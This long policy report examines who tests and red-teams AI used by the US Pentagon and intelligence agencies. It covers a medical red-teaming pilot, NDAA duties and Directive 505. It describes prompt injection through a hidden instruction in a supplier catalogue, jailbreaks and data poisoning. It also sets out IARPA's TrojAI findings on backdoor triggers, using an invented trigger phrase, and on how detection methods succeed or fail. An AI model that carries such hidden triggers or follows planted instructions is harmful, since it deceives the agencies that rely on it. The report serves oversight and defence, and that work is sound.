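The 90-day deadlines fell on 3 September 2026 and the 120-day deadlines on 3 October. A timeline in Small Wars Journal (2026) lists contract terminations among the 90-day tasks, but NSPM-11 sets no date for them. The timeline also gives the roadmap for secure computing 120 days, but the White House allowed 90.

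Clause 3(d) provided for a classified annex within 90 days to deal with "sensitive national security issues". The annex could contain further testing assignments or even identify a lead, which the public text does not, so the public text alone may not show the full division of labour.

The most closely watched product was the revision of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which includes rules for testing them. On 24 July, six weeks before the deadline, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still treated the update as forthcoming. In June, Vincent (2026), in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, reported that a senator had written to the department to ask how the new version would guard against the risks of autonomous weapons and of AI that recommends targets.

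The White House has at least provided a body for policy on national security systems. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), Trump re-established the Committee on National Security Systems under a chair from the National Security Council staff. The chief information officers of the Pentagon and the intelligence community sit on it on behalf of the Secretary and the DNI.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the rest the agencies finished on time, because the agencies could meet most of the deadlines without publishing anything. They must publish the test methods only "where appropriate", after White House review. The risk strategy also goes through review before publication, and NSPM-11 sets no time limit for the reviewers. Agencies can set up partnerships and model exchanges without announcing them, and the roadmap has no publication requirement. A lack of public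 documents in December 2026 is therefore weak evidence that an agency missed its date. It would still be a problem for other testers, such as universities and small civilian agencies, which need to read the methods to adopt them.

The administration's general approach did not change between the two deadlines. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the administration unveiled an accord with AI companies on 29 September, and that the vice president praised its preference for working with them instead of regulating them. This preference fits the reliance on "willing" partners in 4(c).

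### Defenders and critics

The White House defended NSPM-11 mainly as a way to reduce delay. In its fact sheet, it accuses the Biden administration of burdening AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and leaving the military dependent on single vendors. Giovanni Rocco of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also welcomed the memorandum in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, highlighting the updated military policies and the expansion of technical talent. If the White House is right that slow approval kept good tools from soldiers, common test methods could also speed up approval, because agencies would not have to repeat each other's work.

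EPIC, a privacy organisation, took the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for upholding those rights, but it provides no outside check on whether they do so. Horowitz likes the emphasis on accountability and finds more continuity with NSM-25 than change, but he worries about trust, because a system that relies on officials to police themselves works only if they respect institutional checks.

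Nguyen is more favourable and describes the change as bringing testing "in-house" from a civilian standards body. This seems partly right, because the civilian institute lost its place as the companies' primary contact. But NSM-25 had never asked it to check whether a model was fit for a military mission, which is mostly what the test methods in NSPM-11 are for. CAISI also kept its role under the AI Action Plan, so the testing of companies' models for public dangers did not simply move to the Pentagon.

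Nguyen also warns that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and wants Congress to fund independent evaluation. The case for independence is strong because, under NSPM-11, the officials who write the test methods must also bring in the newest models quickly, and a demanding red team would slow them down. Contracts might provide some discipline. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements. Such requirements could oblige a company to give testers access before it gets paid.

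Congress has considered a defence bill that would write some of Directive 3000.09's testing rules for autonomous weapons into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving these weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. A later Secretary could rewrite the directive but could not drop those duties without a new law.

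## Who red-teams the Pentagon's own AI, and what have they found?

No single office red-teams the AI that the Department of Defense uses. The CDAO, which became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, writes guidance and has run pilot exercises. Two other Pentagon offices oversee testing during development and in realistic use, and the armed services and DARPA build tools and teams. In the best-documented exercise, held in autumn 2024, more than 200 clinicians and analysts tested three language models on medical tasks and reported more than 800 potential flaws. Congress has since told the department to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but the provision does not mention red-teaming.

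### Who can insist on a test

If the Air Force turned the air base's supply chatbot into a programme for all its bases, the programme's managers would hear about testing from several Pentagon offices. Few of those offices could delay it if the managers ignored them.

| Office | Work on testing AI | What it can require | What it can only advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO (Super Intelligence Office) | Guidance, shared tools, pilot exercises | Tests of models on platforms it runs itself | How a service tests a system that the service bought |
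| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Oversees developmental testing; has supervised the CDAO since August 2025 | Direction to the services on testing | Use of the methods in its guidebook |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Oversees tests in realistic use | Adequate operational test plans for the largest programmes | Whether to buy or field the system |
| Military services | Test their own systems; build tools and teams | Any test of their own systems | Tests of other services' systems |
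| DARPA | Research on attacks and defences | Terms of its own research contracts | Everything else |

The CDAO's influence depends partly on whom it reports to. The Congressional Research Service traces the office to the Joint AI Center, which the Pentagon set up in 2018 under its chief information officer. In December 2021 the deputy secretary of defense ordered the creation of the CDAO as the center's successor, reporting directly to the deputy secretary. On 14 August 2025 a later deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, moved it down a level, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint AI Center, said the message to the force was "loud and clear: This isn't a priority".

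Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting deputy, gave the opposite view in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He said the office no longer had to maintain its own business staff and could concentrate on delivering tools. That may well be true, but an office judged on delivery has less reason to look for faults. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 gave the CDAO seven "pace-setting projects", and none of them is a red team. The closest, Ender's Foundry, aims to speed up simulation and testing with AI.

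The move also put the CDAO under the same official who oversees developmental testing, which takes place while engineers can still change a design cheaply. Congress has authorised this Under Secretary to give the services direction on research, development, testing and evaluation, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. The Under Secretary could now probably tell the Air Force to red-team its chatbot, but could also tell the CDAO and the testers to work faster.

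So far the office's work on AI testing has mainly produced advice. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) explains to government test teams why they can no longer test many AI components comprehensively. The outputs are hard to predict, a small change in the input can alter them, and developers often change the system before a test report is finished. A good result in one test is therefore limited evidence of how the system will perform in another situation.

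The guidebook's summary recommends four new approaches for testers: joining a project at the start, using formal methods (mathematical techniques for checking how software behaves), making sure each requirement can be tested, and passing their measurements to the people deciding how troops will use the system. Red-teaming is not one of the four, even though the panda experiment exploited a model's sensitivity to small changes. The guidebook also leaves emerging issues in testing generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, to later editions, so a team testing a language model in 2025 had to look elsewhere for much of its method.

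The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has a stronger position. The director reports to the Secretary, approves the operational test plans of the largest weapons programmes, and reports to Congress on the results before full production. A director could reject a drone's test plan if it included no attacks on the drone's image-recognition software. A chatbot that the Air Force licenses would probably be too small a programme for this power to apply.

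The office is also much smaller than it was. In May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and to end its contractor support. Congress limited further cuts that December. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a ban on eliminating certain cyber assessment capabilities or red teams that support operational tests, unless the Secretary first sends Congress a certification. The ban protects people who test networks by attacking them, but does not necessarily cover those who can test AI models that way.

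### The military-medicine pilot

The exercise with more than 200 participants was part of the CDAO's Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program. The CDAO ran it with Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that also worked with NIST on the public exercise of late 2024. The Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) dates the CDAO exercise to autumn 2024. The participants came from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. They tested three popular language models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical advisory chatbot.

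DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025) gives the most detail on the pilot's design. Volunteers acted out realistic situations, such as asking for clinical advice, and used fictional cases to protect patients' privacy. The organisers hid the models' identities to prevent bias, and the Pentagon declined to name them afterwards. A spokesperson said the findings included demographic biases that could affect the military's healthcare system, but would not share much more.

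In an invented example of such a finding, a tester writes two records that describe the same chest pain and differ only in the patient's sex. The model's summary mentions possible heart disease for the man and anxiety for the woman. The difference could be due to bias or to chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The tester would have to run both records many times to be sure.

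The Pentagon reported more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases. Some news outlets left out the word "potential", including CDO Magazine in *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025).

Even with the qualification, the number is hard to interpret because the published accounts don't include the number of attempts. Participants averaged about four findings each. That would be one finding in every five conversations if each participant held 20 conversations with the models, or one in every 25 if each held 100. A hospital might reasonably reject a tool at the higher rate but consider a supervised trial at the lower one.

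The count also doesn't show how many different flaws there were, or separate serious ones, such as a wrong dose, from minor ones, such as a clumsy sentence. Two hundred people testing the same three models will often run into the same problem, so 800 reports could describe 800 flaws or 50. Without a breakdown by model, nobody outside the exercise can tell which of the three did best.

The exercise does support the modest conclusion that medical staff with no special background in hacking can find a lot that looks wrong in a language model's answers. This matters for the argument from scarcity, because the CDAO found more than 200 volunteers who could judge a clinical summary, and a team of expert hackers could not have replaced them. However, acting out ordinary medical work is a mild form of red-teaming. The published descriptions don't mention anyone hiding an instruction in a patient's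 record for the model to follow, which is the medical equivalent of the doctored supplier's catalogue.

The by-products may prove more useful than the count. The Pentagon planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors, and DefenseScoop reported that the CDAO was writing a playbook to help other parts of the department run similar exercises. Language models change so quickly that findings from 2024 are a poor guide to the versions in use two years later, but a good set of test questions can remain useful after the models are replaced. Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that the programme also offered a "bias bounty" in 2024, paying people to find unknown risks in language models, beginning with open-source chatbots.

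Officials also promised that the department would follow all the required risk practices if it fielded the two medical tools and they met the definition of covered AI in NSM-25, a White House national security memorandum. Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026, so any such duty would now have to come from another source.

### Frontier models in everyday use

The Pentagon has greatly expanded its use of language models since the pilot. In December 2025 it announced GenAI.mil, a platform for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok followed on 31 August 2026. Anthropic's Claude is absent because of the company's dispute with the department. A federal judge ruled in late August that the Pentagon's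 action against Anthropic was "illegal and baseless", but the dispute remained unsettled in October.

All three products on the platform have cleared Impact Level 5, an authorisation for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. The authorisation covers only the environment in which a model runs, so it does not show that anyone has red-teamed the model itself. If a supply clerk pasted the doctored catalogue into a secure system, the model might still follow the hidden instruction.

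The CDAO has had a Frontier AI Red Teaming Program "designed to test and benchmark advanced AI systems", according to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*, a commercial summary of budget documents. The CDAO's Responsible AI division supported the programme and supplied technical guardrails for deploying such systems. The summary doesn't give any findings, identify the models or state the size of the team.

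The money is equally hard to follow. The budget line that covered this support received $12.4 million in fiscal 2023, $13.0 million in 2024 and $9.3 million in 2025. The Pentagon requested nothing for 2026, but the work may have moved to another line rather than been cancelled, since HigherGov notes that the department was consolidating and realigning its funding for responsible AI. The old line also paid for toolkits, software and policy work, so red-teaming received less than these totals. By comparison, in 2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies.

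Sharing has gone furthest with software. In its *Statement on DoD 2024* (2024), the CDAO describes the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a programme that develops publicly available products for testing AI and frameworks for using them. A small civilian agency can download these products without asking the Secretary of Defense, but it still needs skilled people to use them.

### AI on the battlefield

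The Army has described its own gaps in unusual detail. In AFCEA's *Army Cyber Researchers Develop AI Red Teaming Capabilities*, apparently from 2024, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point listed the attacks that worried him. An enemy might poison the data that trains a model or manipulate the system to change its output. An enemy who shot down a drone could also extract its model and learn how it works.

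The Army's Threat Systems Management Office already red-teamed Army systems, but Bastian said that it had never done so "from a counter-AI perspective", and that the exercises and playbooks for testing an AI-enabled command system did not really exist. He thought that developing the capability could take another couple of years, mainly because the Army would have to train test engineers and give them easy-to-use tools. His account supports the 2021 commission's claim about scarcity better than the medical pilot does, because it concerns people who can attack military systems.

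Bastian's institute was building one such tool, a platform called PROTECT. A user submits a model and its data, and the platform runs simulated attacks and reports the weaknesses. The institute also had a virtual network, CyberVAN, on which researchers could reproduce anything from a small tactical network to a large office one, so a team could attack the AI together with the computers around it. Bastian gave no results from either, so it isn't clear how often the simulated attacks succeeded or whether anyone then fixed the models.

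The institute works rather like a small pool of expertise that several programmes share. Most of its money comes from other organisations, including Army laboratories, the NSA and DARPA. It had helped to red-team the data and AI of TITAN, an Army system for intelligence and targeting, and was starting on Project Linchpin, the Army's pipeline for building and deploying AI. NSCAI suggested a similar arrangement in July 2020, with a pool inside one military service.

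DARPA's SABER programme, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, is more ambitious because it is meant to produce a model red team as well as techniques. PROTECT can run the attacks its programmers thought of, but a team can notice, for example, that a drone's operators trust a certain warning light and then find a way to switch it off. As a research agency, DARPA can only demonstrate such a team. To keep it going after the programme ends, a military service or the Secretary would have to pay for its staff and give it access to real systems.

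### What the fiscal 2026 act requires

Congress legislates on military AI mainly through the annual defence authorisation act. The latest act became law on 18 December 2025 and runs to 1,259 pages, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). The act's deadlines most relevant to testing are spread over two years.

| Duty | Section | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
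| Set up a steering committee on advanced AI | 1535 | 1 April 2026 |
| Set up a task force on AI "sandboxes", or isolated test environments | 1534 | 1 April 2026 |
| Set up a team on AI model assessment, led by the CDAO | 1533 | 1 June 2026 |
| Adopt a security policy for AI | 1512 | 16 June 2026 |
| Report to Congress on AI security practices and gaps | 1512 | 31 August 2026 |
| Choose lead organisations for different uses of AI | 1533 | 1 January 2027 |
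| Finish a standard assessment framework | 1533 | 1 June 2027 |
| Assess all major AI systems | 1533 | 1 January 2028 |

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) sets the main assessment duty. The assessment team must write a framework with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements, and match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. Congress left the procedures to the team, so the framework could include red-teaming, but it could also consist largely of benchmarks and paperwork.

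The team brings together technology officials from across the department, including the services and the combatant commands. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is not on the list of members, although the Secretary may add other offices. The omission is odd, because the director's staff are the department's most independent testers. The CDAO leads both the team and the rollout of GenAI.mil, so it will help write the test for its own product.

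As part of the framework, the team must write procedures that let the Pentagon use assessments by other executive agencies to meet its own requirements. If CAISI has already measured how susceptible a model is to hidden instructions, for example, the Air Force could accept that result and spend its testers' time on the supply chatbot's stock data. However, the law doesn't require the other agencies to share their results.

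The duty to assess applies only to "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users in the department a year, be tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm, and support military operations or the department's other functions. Systems used only for research or testing are exempt. A chatbot used by twelve supply clerks at each air base would reach the user threshold at its 42nd base. Targeting software with 40 expert users would not reach it, however many lives depended on the software.

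Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, criticise this exclusion because some of the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people. They also consider the timetable slow, since companies release new frontier models many times a year but the first compulsory assessments are due more than two years after the act became law. The user threshold seems the more serious problem, because a late framework can still be useful for the systems it covers, but it can't address a dangerous system that the threshold excludes.

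The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) comes closer to red-teaming. The security policy must address attacks on AI, including jailbreaks, which get a model to break its rules, and prompt injection, the trick in the doctored catalogue. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Protection against jailbreaks is difficult to check without attempting one, so a serious policy would presumably lead to red-teaming. The Secretary had to give two congressional committees a report, due in August, identifying gaps in the department's defences, but did not have to publish it.

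According to the Congressional Research Service, the same act bars the Pentagon from using certain foreign AI, including DeepSeek's systems, but lets the Secretary grant waivers case by case for purposes that include research and evaluation. A military red team that wants to attack a Chinese model would probably need such a waiver.

The steering committee has the broadest remit, but Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. It must produce a policy for evaluating advanced AI, with a report due on 31 January 2027. As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed. They don't treat this as proof of delay, because the department had no duty to announce the committee.

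The department's priorities may matter more than any of these clauses. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Basumallik and colleagues contrast this with Section 1513, in which Congress told the Pentagon to write security requirements for AI contractors and to weigh the drawbacks of delay against the risks. A programme manager who reads both will probably follow the Secretary's, because the Secretary can end the manager's career, which a congressional committee usually can't do.

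### The October 2026 bill and the fiscal 2027 act

Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a bill aimed at models already in use. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, which would cover companies that have AI deals worth $100 million or more with the Department of Defense and meet other conditions. Banks presents it mainly as protection against spies and thieves, while Gillibrand emphasises the lack of "commonsense guardrails" on military AI.

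The Secretary would have 180 days to issue the reporting rules. Companies would have to disclose who can reach a model's weights, and any past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would have to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was "material". They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

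This would give military red-teamers a list of what has already gone wrong, which they badly need. A team that learned of a new jailbreak could try it on the supply chatbot the next day. But most of the information would come from the companies, which have an incentive to delay deciding that a flaw is material. Vincent describes the bill as requiring continuous vetting by the Pentagon, yet the duties she describes fall mostly on contractors. Without its own testers, the department would have little way of noticing flaws that a company had missed.

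The fiscal 2027 defence act could bring further changes. In May 2026 a subcommittee draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, proposed a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Department of Defense. It would also have the CDAO write a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that in June the Senate committee endorsed rules on human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

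The House draft also contained a modest plan to share test sites. The Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center would list every suitable government, university and company test site in the country, along with its equipment and a contact for booking time. The center could also open regional test hubs. The plan covers weapons and new technologies generally, and it would help a team that had testers but no safe place to attack a drone. The list and hubs are still in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill text dated 8 December 2026 that Congress had not yet enacted.

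### What the renaming changed

On paper, the CDAO's new name changed little. The announcement relayed by Newsroom America promised that existing programmes and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted", and described the office's mission as getting tools to troops "at speed and scale". It did not withdraw any of the CDAO's duties under the fiscal 2026 act.

Vincent found that a redesign of the office's website had removed basic details of the office's priorities and structure. The leadership page listed only Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, and Mapes. Spokespersons declined to confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and battlefield intelligence. Savan Kong, formerly the department's chief experience officer, told Vincent that who runs a programme like Maven "isn't a minor detail". An anonymous source suggested that several other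 senior jobs were vacant.

The immediate problem for red-teaming is that other agencies may not know whom to call when they want the crowdsourcing playbook or find a flaw in a model that the Pentagon also uses. The missing names do not show that the office has stopped testing, and the public had seen few test results even before the change. The Pentagon withheld most of the medical findings in January 2025, and the highlights on the CDAO's *Newsroom* page in 2026 were photographs of its leaders at conferences and interviews.

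Congress may instead push for more openness about operational testing. The bill text of 8 December includes a section on the availability of the annual reports of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Director's office could describe an AI system's failures in those reports without the CDAO's permission.

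## What can the Director of National Intelligence require of the intelligence agencies?

The DNI can require the intelligence agencies to follow common rules for testing AI, but cannot order most of their staff to attack a particular system. ODNI's main AI directive, issued in January 2025, requires regular testing but does not mention red-teaming. A year later, ODNI's research arm finished a long study of hidden behaviour planted in AI models and recommended that organisations set up dedicated AI red teams. In the summer of 2026, the office shrank by about 30% within weeks. Its new director, Jay Clayton, has since also become head of the president's AI task force.

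### Rules, money and people

Congress put the DNI's duties on AI into law and expanded them in December 2025. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* reproduces the current text. The director must set policies on how the agencies acquire, use and maintain AI, and review them every year. The intelligence community's chief AI officer must set standards for the secure computing environments in which agencies test a model before acquiring it. The policies apply as far as possible to publicly available models, such as commercial chatbots, that agencies run on classified systems.

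The DNI can set strict requirements. For example, Congress gave the DNI 60 days, until 16 February 2026, to write standards requiring the agencies and their contractors to remove the DeepSeek application from national security systems. The standards must include exceptions for research, which should let intelligence red teams study the application.

The DNI also influences spending by giving agency heads guidance on the AI portion of the National Intelligence Program, the community's main budget. A director who wanted more red-teaming could ask every agency to set money aside for it. But the Secretary of Defense controls a separate budget for military intelligence, and the DNI has less control over the main one than this role suggests. Project 2025's *Mandate for Leadership*, a conservative policy book, argues that the lawmakers who created the post "traded away" the power to direct budgets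 across the whole community, including the Pentagon's agencies. It adds that they required the CIA to report to the DNI but gave the DNI no explicit power to direct it. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, declined to be the first DNI because of these compromises. The book is partisan, but few people in either party would dispute its account of the director's weakness.

The DNI can also bring staff from several agencies together in a joint centre to work on one problem, as the National Counterintelligence and Security Center does. A centre for AI red-teaming would be much like the national hub that Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz proposed in 2020, but the DNI would have to borrow most of its testers.

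Suppose the DNI wants five NSA testers to spend a month attacking a model at the Treasury's small intelligence office. The director can write the rules for the test and ask both agencies to budget for it. But in practice, the director would need the cooperation of the Secretary of Defense to get the testers released, and the secretary might need them elsewhere.

### What Directive 505 requires

Intelligence Community Directive 505 sets out the community's general rules for AI. Avril Haines signed it as DNI on 17 January 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended. Under Trump, ODNI made technical amendments to reflect new executive orders, mainly on diversity and gender, and seems to have changed nothing else.

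ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires each agency to name a chief AI officer, who sits on a council under the chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community. Agencies must enter their models in a central registry and give at least 30 days' notice of an expected change to an AI system that could seriously harm another agency's work. The community's chief AI officer must also set up procedures for sharing information with the Department of Defense when a contractor's AI shows safety or security risks. Those procedures could allow a red team's findings to pass from one agency to another, even if the testers remain at their own agencies.

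The duty to test is much narrower. Agencies must test their AI for "unexpected performance shifts", continuously or as often as each agency considers necessary. If an intelligence unit ran its own version of the supply chatbot, it could meet this requirement by checking the chatbot's answers monthly, without testing how it handles the doctored catalogue.

The directive does, however, let agency staff use "malicious techniques" against the community's AI for an authorised purpose such as testing, if their own agency's chief AI officer approves beforehand. This is a sensible precaution, since a colleague's unannounced attack looks much like a spy's. But it would complicate a shared red team, because an NSA tester whom the CIA invited to attack one of its models would need approval from the NSA's AI chief, and presumably the CIA's permission too. The directive exempts tests of products that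 an agency is only considering buying, so attacks are easiest to arrange before a purchase.

Another clause gives agencies a practical reason to red-team. Each agency's AI chief must decide whether a system could reveal or recreate classified data it has processed. If it could, the agency should normally give all the system's output the highest classification of any data it has processed. The obvious way to find out is to have someone try to extract the data. An agency in a hurry could instead assume the system would reveal it and mark all output top secret, which would be safe but make the system far less useful.

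Several kinds of AI fall outside the directive. One exemption covers AI that a parent department supplies, if staff don't use it for intelligence and it doesn't run on intelligence networks. The Pentagon's rules therefore apply when an Air Force intelligence officer drafts a leave request on GenAI.mil. Agencies can also waive the minimum risk practices for their own systems. They must report each waiver to the community's chief AI officer within three days, but the directive doesn't mention any power to overturn one.

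Congress has come closer to requiring red-teaming than ODNI has. In a law of December 2023, it told the DNI to specify when agencies should test models for vulnerability to "techniques meant to undermine the availability, integrity, or privacy" of an AI system, which describes red-teaming without using the word. Congress set a deadline of 22 December 2024, but Haines didn't sign Directive 505 until 17 January 2025. The directive doesn't specify when agencies should run these tests, which leaves the DNI to do so in supporting guidance.

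### The foundations and the missing standard

Directive 505 also relies in part on NSM-25, a memorandum that Trump rescinded, along with "associated guidance," in June 2026. The directive requires a risk management framework that includes, at a minimum, the practices in NSM-25 and a companion document. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list of the rules in force, still included 505 in July 2026. The directive probably remains in force, because it also cites the National Security Act and other laws as its authority. It is much less clear whether agencies must still follow the minimum practices drawn from NSM-25.

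An AI assurance standard could have specified which red-team findings should stop an agency from using a model, and given agencies a common basis for relying on each other's tests. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked ODNI to publish one under Directive 505, which authorizes the intelligence community's chief AI officer to issue such standards.

A year later, the community's public web page on AI policy did not list the standard. It listed the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, a set of ethical principles, the companion document to NSM-25, and interim guidance on acquiring and using foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt). The omission is only moderate evidence that ODNI had not finished the standard. ODNI could have kept it off the public page. The page may also have been out of date, since it still listed the companion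 document a month after Trump rescinded NSM-25.

ODNI now has a stronger reason to finish, because the December 2025 amendments make it a legal duty to set standards for testing models in proportion to risk. Congress listed nine qualities that the standards should cover, including performance, safety, fairness and lawfulness. Security against attack is not on the list, although one of the listed qualities, "trustworthiness", could cover it. Congress's examples, machine translation and object detection and recognition, come from an older generation of AI than today's chatbots and agents.

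The same amendments require the community's chief information officer to identify, by 18 December 2026, the AI systems that other agencies could most easily reuse. Agencies must then adopt policies that promote sharing the code and models, including model weights, as far as is practical. As with the model exchanges under NSPM-11, one agency's red-teaming of a model could then serve every other agency that uses it.

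### TrojAI

The DNI can also pay for research that no single agency would fund. ODNI includes the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which Horizon describes as the intelligence community's counterpart to DARPA. In 2020, IARPA started the TrojAI programme to find "trojans", hidden behaviours deliberately planted in an AI model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports the results.

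A trojan stays dormant until the model receives a particular trigger. For example, someone who tampered with the supply chatbot's training data could make it reveal the hidden stock levels whenever a request contained the words "blue heron invoice". The chatbot would pass every ordinary test, and a red team that could only type questions would almost certainly miss the trojan too, because nobody would think of the phrase.

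TrojAI therefore concentrated on inspecting the finished model. The researchers assumed that the defender has the model but knows little about how someone else trained it, which is the usual position of an agency that downloads or buys one. The programme worked as a series of contests:

1. NIST trained a set of models, planted trojans in some of them, and published a portion for practice.
2. Research teams wrote software to estimate how likely it was that a given model contained a trojan.
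3. NIST ran the software on models that the teams had never seen, on isolated machines without internet access, so that nobody could solve the puzzle by hand.
4. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard, which outside teams could also enter.

The first contest, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later ones covered text analysis, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and, from April 2024, large language models.

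This was already a modest form of pooling. An intelligence research agency paid, and a civilian agency ran the tests with specialists from Johns Hopkins University, Carnegie Mellon University and Sandia National Laboratories. The test server needed only six graphics processors, which NIST later replaced with four newer ones. Reese and colleagues admit that they had hoped more outside researchers would take part.

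Two methods of detecting trojans worked best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works well on small models, but is much less effective on large ones, where a trojan's traces are tiny compared with everything else. Trigger inversion reconstructs the trigger that would cause a suspicious response. It needs far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method, especially on the larger models in later contests.

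The contests scored each detector by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a detector that scores 1.0 separates the two perfectly. In the language-model contest of April 2024, four teams' best detectors scored 1.0.

The four detectors earned those perfect scores in an official test where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators tried them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guesswork. Twelve models are a small sample, and the scores of detectors from an earlier contest on question-answering models barely fell in a similar check. Still, an attacker may not mind an unreliable trigger, because one that works only 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten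 independent attempts.

Evaluators had more success with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity while it runs. The probes recognised active trojans with a median score of 0.993. But the evaluators had planted those trojans, so they could train the probes on examples of each one at work, which a real defender would not have.

False alarms were a persistent problem, because models can develop weaknesses that look like trojans without anyone planting them. A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may use the grass to recognise a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut as if it were a planted trigger. Suppose one model in 100 contains a trojan, and a detector catches 95% of trojans but also flags 5% of clean models. Only about one alarm in six would be real. Automated detection would therefore reduce the need for scarce experts but not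 remove it, because someone with considerable skill would still have to sort the real alarms from the false ones.

Users may not know what to watch for even after a correct alarm. FEUD, a tool from the programme, turned suspected triggers in an image classifier into pictures for people to interpret. In a 2024 competition, 92% of survey participants recognised a clownfish from FEUD's pictures, but only 5% recognised wood grain, which is below the 12.5% expected from random guessing among the eight options.

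Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a trojan an unsolved problem. Several techniques weaken trojans without much harm to the model's ordinary abilities, but none guarantees that the model is clean. They call large language models a "security crisis" because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the direction of a conversation. The programme left out reasoning models, AI agents and most models with more than seven billion parameters, so its results are of limited use for judging the frontier models that agencies now want to use.

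For organisations that deploy AI in critical systems, the researchers recommend a dedicated "AI Red Team" or a certification body to test models before deployment. They don't specify whether agencies should share one. Combining detectors from different research teams worked better than combining several from one team, which favours sharing tools. But techniques that worked on images often failed on language, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them. The 2021 proposal for shared red teams partly depended on the assumption that testers' methods carry over from one system to the next, which this finding weakens.

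TrojAI's recommendation also reveals a gap in ODNI's rules. An agency could comply fully with Directive 505's testing clause without ever looking for a trojan, because a trojan does not cause a performance shift until someone triggers it.

### A smaller office

ODNI has lost many of the people it needs for coordination. The office depends heavily on staff on loan from the agencies it oversees. *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026) reports that hundreds of employees were fired, took early retirement or went back to their home agencies under Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's first DNI of this term, and Bill Pulte, who became acting director on 19 June 2026.

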